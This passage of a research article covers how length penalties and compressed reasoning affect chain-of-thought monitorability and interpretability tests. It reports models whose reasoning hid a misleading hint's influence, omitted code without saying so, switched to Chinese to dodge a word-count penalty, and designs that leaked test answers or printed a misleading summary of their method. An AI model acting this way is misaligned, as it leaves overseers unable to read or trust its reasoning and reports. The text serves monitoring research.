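Something like this seems to have happened. The MATS researchers applied both definitions to Arora and Zanette's trained models. When they counted all mentions of the hint, their results matched the published ones within the margin of error for all but one version. When they counted only reasoning that relied on the hint, the share rose as the penalty increased.

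The definition doesn't account for every difference, because the rates also depended heavily on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The MATS researchers had to try several positions before reproducing the earlier figures. Still, their definition is closer to what a reader needs, since a text that mentions an influence only to dismiss it is misleading, though a bare mention could prompt a suspicious reader to look further.

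### Cheaper methods and missing code

The MATS researchers also found that the penalty changed how models did other tasks. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. After training with an α of 0.4, it was right 84 percent of the time. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and reported no errors.

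The researchers ran the test only 100 times per model, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The model still used the careful method when the prompt asked for step-by-step work. The penalty had changed which method it chose at the start of its reasoning, even though the training contained only mathematics. A reader could at least see the change, because the model wrote out its paragraph-by-paragraph check when it did one.

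In one type of programming task, the model had to move a function out of a larger block of code, update anything that used it, and return the complete program. On two of these tasks, the most heavily trained model often made the required change and then stopped before copying out the rest of the code. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model included that part and its performance recovered completely.

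The model had therefore left out only text that it would have copied unchanged, but a user who ran the program would have found it broken. Another language model read the reasoning for signs of the omission and found none. This is the study's clearest case of a length penalty changing behaviour in a way that the chain of thought did not reveal.

Other effects were milder. On requests involving fraud or deception, the trained models refused bluntly more often and explained their refusals less often. On 100 ordinary conversations, Qwen3-4B's answers looked much the same with and without the penalty.

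### Can a reader predict the next answer?

A hint test checks for one influence at a time. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, also tested whether a model's reasoning helps an observer predict its answers to new questions. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure:

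- a fixed limit that cuts off any response that exceeds it
- a target length in each prompt, with a penalty for writing more or less
- a reward for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

They tested the models with target lengths at three different targets, which made 15 settings in all. In each test, other language models saw a question and the trained model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question. They did this with and without the chain of thought. The score is

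$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

where each a is the share of correct predictions. If the reasoning raises that share from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 6 of every 20 errors and the gain is 30 percent.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Target lengths made Olmo3-7B's reasoning about 70 percent shorter and cut its gain from 38.4 to around 21 percent. But rewarding Qwen3-8B for relatively short attempts shortened its reasoning by 65 percent and raised the gain from 29.8 to 33.1 percent. The fixed limit shortened reasoning by 42 percent in Qwen3-8B and 29 percent in Olmo3-7B without reducing the gain. Length pressure can therefore make reasoning much shorter without making it less useful for prediction.

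Most of the losses came from the models' answers rather than from what the text left out. The trained models were often less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, and no explanation can help an observer predict a random choice. Across the 15 settings, the change in gain correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at only 0.46 with the change in length.

One task was to predict diabetes from patients' records. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99 percent of the others. After training with target lengths, at the middle setting, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but the gain fell from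 76.7 to 11.8 percent.

The reasoning text did become more misleading in cases where a change in the question led the model to change its answer. The original models' reasoning already misled the observers slightly in these cases, and length training reduced the accuracy of the observers' predictions by another 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### What the shorter text leaves out

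Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could detect particular influences. Its score is roughly the share of real influences it detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Random guessing would score 0.25.

In one test, the model received information about a user's preferences, such as their political views, and could adjust its advice to please the user. Shortening the reasoning by up to 70 percent never lowered the score by more than 0.08. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to it.

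The other test used 150 medical questions with a misleading sentence added, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With the shortest target length, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended more on how far training had shortened a model's usual reasoning than on the number of tokens left. Heavily compressed Olmo3-7B scored 0.49, while moderately compressed Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 despite writing less.

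The two Qwen models' reasoning obscured the influence in different ways. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning left out the misleading sentence in 40 percent of the answers that followed it, up from 6 percent. The reasoning gave a medical argument instead. Qwen3-4B's reasoning more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached independently. This happened in 37 percent of such answers, up from 11 percent. A search for mentions of the sentence would count these answers as faithful.

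This seems to conflict with the MATS results, since both teams trained a version of Qwen3-4B. The difference could come from the kind of penalty, the kind of hint or the scoring, and neither team varied all of these. Together, the results suggest that heavy length pressure can cause omissions but doesn't always do so. Earlier evidence is also mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks in work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) but had no consistent effect in work by MacDermott and colleagues (2025).

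### Longer reasoning and larger training runs

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability on a much broader set of tests, including hints, impossible programming tasks and attempts at sabotage. Monitors given only a model's actions and final answers did much worse than those given its chain of thought. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But the comparisons of reasoning length mostly changed how much a finished model reasoned, so they don't show what happens when a model is trained to be brief.

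They also followed two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex run. Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the amount of reasoning. In two simple hint tests, o3 became harder to monitor during training, probably because it had begun reasoning less on those questions.

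OpenAI suggests two ways to recover some of what brief reasoning leaves out. Developers can use a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can match the ability of a larger model reasoning at low effort and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. They can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and give the monitor the new chain of thought, which revealed more than the model's answer did.

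### When the text stops making sense

A more serious worry is that models will develop a shorthand that people can't follow. Ordinary language is redundant, so a model trained to use fewer tokens could in principle replace it with a denser code.

One group of researchers tried to produce this deliberately and failed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a token budget, deducting 0.002 from the reward for every token above or below it. A correct answer 500 tokens over budget earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer of the right length. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its responses to be exactly 50 tokens long.

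A gentler version lowered the budget gradually. By the end, the model wrote about 180 tokens per response, but its accuracy had fallen from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent. Its responses were not always coherent, though a reader could generally follow them. The researchers found no good example of reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. They used small models, so larger ones might still produce such reasoning.

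The same group did get nonsense in two other ways. When they made a model choose its tokens more randomly during training, it began to scatter odd words and fragments of other languages through otherwise normal reasoning. When they rewarded a model for differing from its original version, it often solved the problem legibly and then added hundreds of punctuation marks. In both cases, the model appeared to ignore the nonsense. That may not hold for larger models, because in an earlier experiment DeepSeek-R1 became much less accurate when researchers removed the unreadable parts of its reasoning.

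A length target can also cause nonsense when it is set too high. One researcher was training a small model to forecast events, and its reasoning kept getting shorter. When the researcher penalized it for straying too far from 1,000 tokens, the model wrote strange, rambling text. A target of about 1,600 tokens produced complete gibberish, while a looser target of around 600 gave normal reasoning. This is only an anecdote, since the researcher had deleted most of the logs, but it suggests that the model was padding its text rather than compressing it.

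In MacDermott and colleagues' experiment, models avoided a penalty on the number of words by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is usually written without spaces between words, which may be why a simple word count missed most of the text. Someone who knows only English could not read the reasoning, but someone who reads Chinese could.

Guan and colleagues produced a more drastic breakdown by rewarding a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The chains of thought became much shorter, and some were eventually a single filler word such as "Weasel". This training rewarded obscurity directly, so the result doesn't show that a length penalty would have the same effect.

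### Reasoning in internal states

Some developers remove most of the words by using latent reasoning, in which a model replaces written steps with a small number of internal states. These states are lists of numbers that the model passes from one step to the next. This takes less computation than writing hundreds of tokens, but it leaves no text for a person to read in place of those steps. The states resemble the private codes that agents learn with an information bottleneck.

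A monitor can instead examine the network's activity directly or use a tool that translates its internal states back into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares these methods with ordinary monitoring on mathematics and question answering, again by testing whether a monitor can detect reliance on a hint. The results depended more on the task and on how much of the network the monitor could access than on whether the model reasoned in words or in internal states. One feature of the task that mattered was how much the correct answer limits the reasoning that could support it.

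A particular influence can therefore still be detectable without the text. But detecting one influence researchers already had in mind is much easier than predicting what a model will do in general. Detection also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have.

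## How can an experiment tell a readable rule from a hidden shortcut?

Most of the experiments so far measured reward, size or robustness, and a few identified the cue that an agent relied on. To tell whether compression produces readable rules or hidden shortcuts, researchers would have to vary the pressure to compress, work out which rule each policy follows, and separately test whether people can predict what the policy will do. No published study appears to have done all three with agents, but the door task is small enough to show how such an experiment could work.

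### Planting the cue

In the training rooms, the matching door is again on the left 95 percent of the time, but this time the designers set that rate themselves, so they know exactly how reliable the cue is. They also leave a fifth of the 90 pairings of a key symbol with a wrong-door symbol out of training, to help catch an agent that has only memorised its training rooms.

Each run limits one of three resources: the information that reaches the part of the network that chooses actions, the number of neurons, or the number of connections. A pilot study would set five levels for each limit, from one that hardly affects training to one at which most agents fail. The limit on information is a penalty per bit, and "go left" becomes the better policy when that penalty reaches about 0.17 points, if not sooner. Some of the five penalties should therefore be well below 0.17 points and some above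 it.

The experiment also uses two sets of training rooms. Every room in the first set has the same layout and colours, while the rooms in the second vary in size, colours and distances. The matching door is on the left 95 percent of the time in both sets, because if the cue were also less reliable in the varied rooms, nobody could tell which change had mattered.

That makes 30 combinations (5 levels × 3 resources × 2 sets of rooms). Training ten agents for each combination, every one with a different random seed, takes 300 runs. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the rooms. Ten agents give only a rough estimate of how often a combination produces the shortcut. If three of the ten learned it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 7 to 65 percent, so the trend across the five levels matters more than the result at any one of them.

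Another 20 runs, ten on each set of rooms, have no limit but train for as long as the runs with one, because training time alone can change what a network learns. The addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied learned their general method only late in training, so comparing against networks that stopped early would confuse the effect of the limit with that of training time.

The experiment also has to control for reward, because a heavily compressed policy may be easy to read only because it does less. The researchers save copies of every network during training and compare each compressed policy with an unlimited one that earned the same reward. Two policies with equal reward can still follow different rules. For example, an average reward of 0.95 can come from "go left" or from a matching policy that makes a mistake in one room out of twenty.

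### Which rule does the policy follow?

A conflict test puts the agent in situations where the intended rule and the suspected shortcut call for different actions. Here, those are rooms where the matching door is on the right. The test also needs rooms with the match on the left, because a policy that always went right would get a perfect score on the conflict rooms alone.

| Policy | Correct, match on the left | Correct, match on the right |
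|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | 100% | 100% |
| Go left | 100% | 0% |
| Go right | 0% | 100% |
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% |

The best model for this part of the experiment is a follow-up to the study by Langosco and colleagues, in which maze agents trained on a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In the follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the original test was flawed because, at the low resolution the agent sees, lines vanished about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents in all. Most still preferred the gem to the red line.

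They measured ability separately from preference. They measured ability by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about four for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference as the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible second one about 20 percent of the time, so they treated 80 percent as a full preference.

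When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the gem, though others that differed only in their random seed still chose the gem. A screen makes yellow from red and green, which the agent receives as separate channels. The difference seemed to depend on which channel an agent had come to rely on, although it looked as if some agents had learned shape and others colour. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channels explain a good part of the behaviour but not all of it.

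A conflict test can decide between two rules that the researchers have thought of, but the agent may be following a third. An agent that seems to choose the left door may instead be choosing the door nearer the entrance, or keeping to one wall. Testing it in mirrored rooms and in rooms where the entrance has moved would distinguish these rules. The hint tests on language models have the same limitation, since they detect only the influence of hints that researchers planted.

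### Can a reader predict what it will do?

The second measurement tests how well people can predict the policy's choices. One group reads an explanation of the policy and never sees it act. Another group gets no explanation but watches the policy in 20 training rooms. Both groups then predict which door it will open in the same 40 new rooms. Half of these rooms have the match on the right, because in ordinary training rooms someone who always answered "left" would be right at least 95 percent of the time, whichever rule the policy followed.

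*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions with it minus the share without it. The group that watches the agent is a more demanding baseline than people who know nothing, since people often learn to predict things by watching them. But watching has a weakness that is useful in this experiment. In about 36 percent of 20-room samples, no room has the match on the right, so the matching rule and "go left" look identical.

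Each person should judge only one policy, because someone who has just caught one agent going left will suspect the next. Two randomly chosen runs from each combination, including the unlimited ones, make 64 policies. With ten readers per policy in each group, the experiment requires 1,280 people. The explanation writers must not know the results of the conflict test, because they could include those results in their explanations.

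Parts of this experiment have precedents. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study in which people predicted a pole-balancing policy's choices from a decision tree, a list of rules or a small network. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) adds a useful control in which some participants first watched a simulated car succeed and others watched it crash, although the policy was the same. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that asking people to predict the next action doesn't test an explanation that already states it, and suggests also having them pick the agent's goal from a list. For the door agent, the list would have to include "reach the left-hand door".

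Asking people to rate an explanation is no substitute for testing whether it helps them predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 people predicted the next move of an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The best machine-written explanations came from a language model given the relevant branch of a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour. They raised the odds of a correct prediction about fourfold compared with no explanation. People predicted about as well with them as with a human expert's explanations, though they preferred the expert's. When the language model worked from raw records of the agent's behaviour, its explanations led to much worse predictions, yet people liked them about as much as the tree-based ones. Some participants acknowledged that these explanations didn't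 fit what the agent was doing but still rated them at least as highly, because they could have been true of some other agent. People also failed to spot invented facts.

Readers may also supply a sensible purpose of their own. In the same work, GPT-4 explained moves that could have come from either an agent that clears rubble as soon as it finds it or one that explores every room first. Without the decision tree, its explanations described the first kind of agent and identified none of the second kind's strategies correctly. Readers of the door experiment will probably assume that the agent matches symbols, because keys normally fit matching locks. To measure this effect, the experiment should give some readers an explanation of a different policy. If they predict as well as readers given the correct explanation, the content of the explanation did not affect their scores.

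Formal notation doesn't remove the problem. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check whether rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when, guaranteed that a team of agents would win a game of capture the flag. On average, people chose the right one of three possible answers 45 percent of the time, and they tended to say that the rules guaranteed a win. When the rules allowed the team to lose, most answers were wrong, and people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 earlier papers that presented such rules as interpretable and found that none had tested that claim on anyone except the paper's own authors. Checking every plan that a set of rules allows is harder than predicting one agent's next step, so readers in the door experiment should do better, but a tendency to approve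 rules would be just as harmful there.

### Four policies with invented results

The numbers below are made up to show how the two measurements combine.

| Policy | Correct, match on left | Correct, match on right | Predictions right, with explanation | Predictions right, from examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 95% | 72% | Readable rule |
| B | 99% | 97% | 70% | 71% | Opaque rule |
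| C | 99% | 2% | 97% | 74% | Readable shortcut |
| D | 98% | 4% | 53% | 73% | Opaque shortcut |

Policy D matters most. Suppose the people who explained it found neurons that respond to the symbols and concluded that the agent compares them. Suppose their readers then predicted "right" in the conflict rooms and were wrong nearly every time, while people who had only watched the agent did better. The explanation would have made the readers' predictions worse.

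Real results would be messier, since an agent might match some symbols and go left for the rest. The researchers should therefore fix the boundaries between the verdicts before seeing any results, and allow for a mixed category. They should also report both readers' scores, not only the difference between them. If people can already predict "go left" perfectly from examples, an explanation can't improve their score, even though the policy is readable.

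### Checking the explanation itself

Low scores from readers may mean that the policy is opaque or that the explanation is wrong. Suppose the explanation of policy A is a circuit of eight components that compares the key's symbol with the symbols on the doors. Barez and colleagues define two scores for such a claim, where M is performance on the task:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M(\text{circuit off})}{M(\text{full})}\qquad\text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(\text{only circuit on})}{M(\text{full})}$$

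A low necessity score can show that the policy doesn't use a circuit, but the score depends on the rooms used in the test. If the agent falls back on going left when the comparison is switched off, it still succeeds in 95 percent of the training rooms, so a vital circuit scores only 0.05. The score rises to 0.5 in rooms where the match is equally often on either side, and to 1 after subtracting the half that guessing would get right. A second mechanism that takes over when the circuit is switched off can also hide the circuit's importance. The score can overstate importance too, because switching off almost any large group of components does some damage. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the circuit with random groups of the same size and checking that other abilities survive.

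A sufficiency test can show that a circuit lacks something essential. It misleads when the selected components perform the task only because everything else is turned off. The pruning method in the Anthropic fellow's replication produced circuits of this kind, which the full model did not use.

Few published circuits would pass strict versions of these tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested whether each of six circuits performs as well as the full model, whether removing it removes all trace of the ability, and whether all its connections are necessary. The two circuits that programmers had built into a network by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained networks, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none. The discovered circuits were still far better than random ones, so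 it is fairer to call them partly right than wrong.

The scores also depend on whether the activity of a switched-off component is replaced with zero, its average, or its value on another input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), researchers who had made a different choice might have found a different circuit and so a different algorithm. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to check whether the one that performed better on new examples also scored higher on a standard faithfulness measure. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4 percent of pairs when switched-off components were given their values from other inputs, and in 53.4 percent when they were set to zero. With zeros, the higher-scoring circuit performed about 25 percentage points worse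 on average.

This probably happens because the remaining components receive inputs they never normally get, and circuits that happen to work on those inputs score well. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals, 96 of 100 selected errors reversed. Their standard for the better circuit also involves replacing activity, so they are comparing one imperfect test with another. A gap of 25 points is hard to dismiss for that reason, but many of the gaps with the milder replacement were only a point or two.

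Switching off everything outside the circuit at once can also hide missing components whose effects cancel out. Suppose two components outside the circuit push the agent towards the right-hand door by +3 and −3. With both off, the result is the same as with both on, so the circuit looks complete. Switching off a random selection of outside components will sometimes remove one and leave the other, which exposes the omission. An adversarial version of the test searches for the selection that does the most damage. Both versions can reject a correct circuit because they put the network into states that never occur in use, and the adversarial search can also exploit noise. One safeguard is to use the same selection for a whole batch of rooms, so that the search can't tailor it to each room.

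A nonsense task tests the extraction method. The researchers assign a door to each symbol at random and look for a circuit in the same network that follows this rule. If they find one as small and accurate as the circuit for matching, then small size and accuracy are no evidence that the network learned to match. Failing to find one is only weakly reassuring, because a method that rejects nonsense can still choose wrongly between two sensible rules, such as matching and "go left."

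Repeating the extraction with new random seeds shows whether the circuit is one of many that would have worked. But a biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time, and agreement between runs is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance. When Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction from one of their networks, the most important groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, where 1 is complete agreement. That was only slightly more than the overlap of 0.75 to 0.77 between random choices of the same size.

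The most direct check is to use the explanation to predict behaviour in rooms that weren't used to find it, especially conflict rooms. This exposes an explanation that relies on the shortcut. A circuit run alone can fail in a new room because the rest of the network is missing, so researchers should compare the prediction with the intact network's behaviour.

### Practising on networks with known mechanisms

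Researchers have to test a method on networks whose mechanisms are already known to learn how often it gets the right answer, because none of these checks shows that. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow particular programs, so the correct circuit for each is known. Geng and colleagues used ten of them. On one, when activations outside the circuit were replaced with zeros, the faithfulness score gave the wrong result in 72 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one.

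*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) turns InterpBench into a test for language models that write explanations. The test contains 84 circuits with 163 components of known function. The agent receives a circuit and has to work out what each component does. Explaining the 64 policies in the door experiment would be a lot of work for people, and it would be sensible to require any language model used instead to pass this test first.

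Korznikov and colleagues similarly used their readable language model to compare two popular tools for finding features. The sparse autoencoder uses only a layer's output, while the transcoder also uses the layer's input. The sparse autoencoder's features scored 0.47 for similarity to the model's real neurons and the transcoder's scored 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Both tools had the right number of features and the right number active at once, which nobody would know in an ordinary model.

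Known mechanisms are tidy by design, and the InterpBench programs do simple things such as counting and sorting. A method could handle these and still fail on a network that learned its own solution in training. Even so, testing methods on known mechanisms is an easy way to rule some out. For the door task, the researchers can build one network that matches, one that goes left and one that stores a table, and mix them in with the trained networks without telling the explainers. They can also scramble the numbers that pass between the matching network's two halves, in a way that the second half undoes. The network behaves exactly as before, so any drop in the readers' scores is due to the scrambling.

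### How cheap measures go wrong

A full test with readers is slow, so researchers will want measures that a computer can calculate. These are reasonable for choosing which explanations to test. Optimising them causes problems, because an explanation can easily score well on any of them while giving readers a false idea of the policy.

The smallest possible circuit has no components and always outputs "left". Like the one-leaf tree, it agrees with the matching rule in most training rooms, so a search for the smallest circuit with at least 90 percent agreement could return this empty circuit.

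A decision tree can need only one question if the feature it tests already encodes the decision. For example, "Does the network's match detector respond to the left door?" looks like the matching rule, but the detector may have learned to respond to position.

Running time favours stored answers, because a table of every room needs only one lookup. But a reader who took the table for the agent's real method would wrongly expect the agent to fail on an unfamiliar pair of symbols. Running time also depends on details of the software. When Kohler and colleagues timed policies before rewriting them in one plain style, policies of the same type but very different sizes scored almost the same.

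A program can have a short description length and look readable only because it calls a well-named function. For example, its single line could call a function named "matching_door" that contains an entire neural network or simply returns "left".

Siu and colleagues tested sets of rules that ranged from 17 to 49 symbols and found that neither length nor depth of nesting significantly affected how often people were right. The range was narrow, and the difference between 50 symbols and a million surely matters, but a modest reduction in size may not help people.

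Using a language model as the reader comes closest to the real test, but the language model can also be fooled. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents design new models for predicting numbers from tables of data, aiming to improve both accuracy and a readability score. The score measured how well GPT-4o could answer questions about a designed model, such as what it would predict for a given input, using only the text that the model printed about itself. The best designs were much more readable than standard models of similar accuracy, and they helped other AI agents analyse data.

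Some designs broke the instructions by including the answers to the test questions in their printed text. Singh and colleagues caught this because they had kept back 157 of their 200 questions, and these designs did much worse on those. Some of the best designs had a subtler problem. They printed a simple equation but used a more complicated predictor to make their predictions. The equation is a fair summary if it closely matches the predictor, and these designs did well on the new questions too. But a door agent built the same way could print "opens the door that matches the key", go left in every room, and still be right in 95 percent of them. New questions expose this only if they include conflict rooms, where the matching door is not on the left.

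Different language models gave similar scores when used as the reader, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. Singh and colleagues leave open how well any of these models represents a human reader. In the door experiment, language models could read all 320 policies and people could read the 64. Comparing their results on those 64 would show how far to trust the language models.

### What would count for each hypothesis

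The hopeful hypothesis predicts that as the limits tighten, agents will solve the conflict rooms at least as often as unlimited agents with the same reward, and readers given an explanation will outperform readers given examples by a wider margin. This result would be most convincing if it appeared in both sets of rooms and the explanations had passed their checks.

The worried hypothesis is supported only if, in the same runs, more of the compressed agents go left and people who read explanations of those agents do no better than people who watched them, or do worse, as with policy D. Explanations of unlimited agents with the same reward must also still work, and the method must have recognised "go left" in the network built to do it. Otherwise the explainers may be at fault. The effect should be worst at moderate limits, since the strictest limits leave agents little except "go left".

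Several likely results would support neither hypothesis. If compressed agents go left and every reader can tell, compression has encouraged a shortcut without hiding it. If uncompressed agents go left just as often, the cue caused the shortcut, as it seems to have done in CoinRun. If readers do better with compressed policies, but not when reward is equal, the compressed policies were easier to read only because they did less. And if limiting connections helps readers while limiting neurons confuses them, as the work on language models suggests, both hypotheses are too general, and the question has to be answered separately for each kind of limit.
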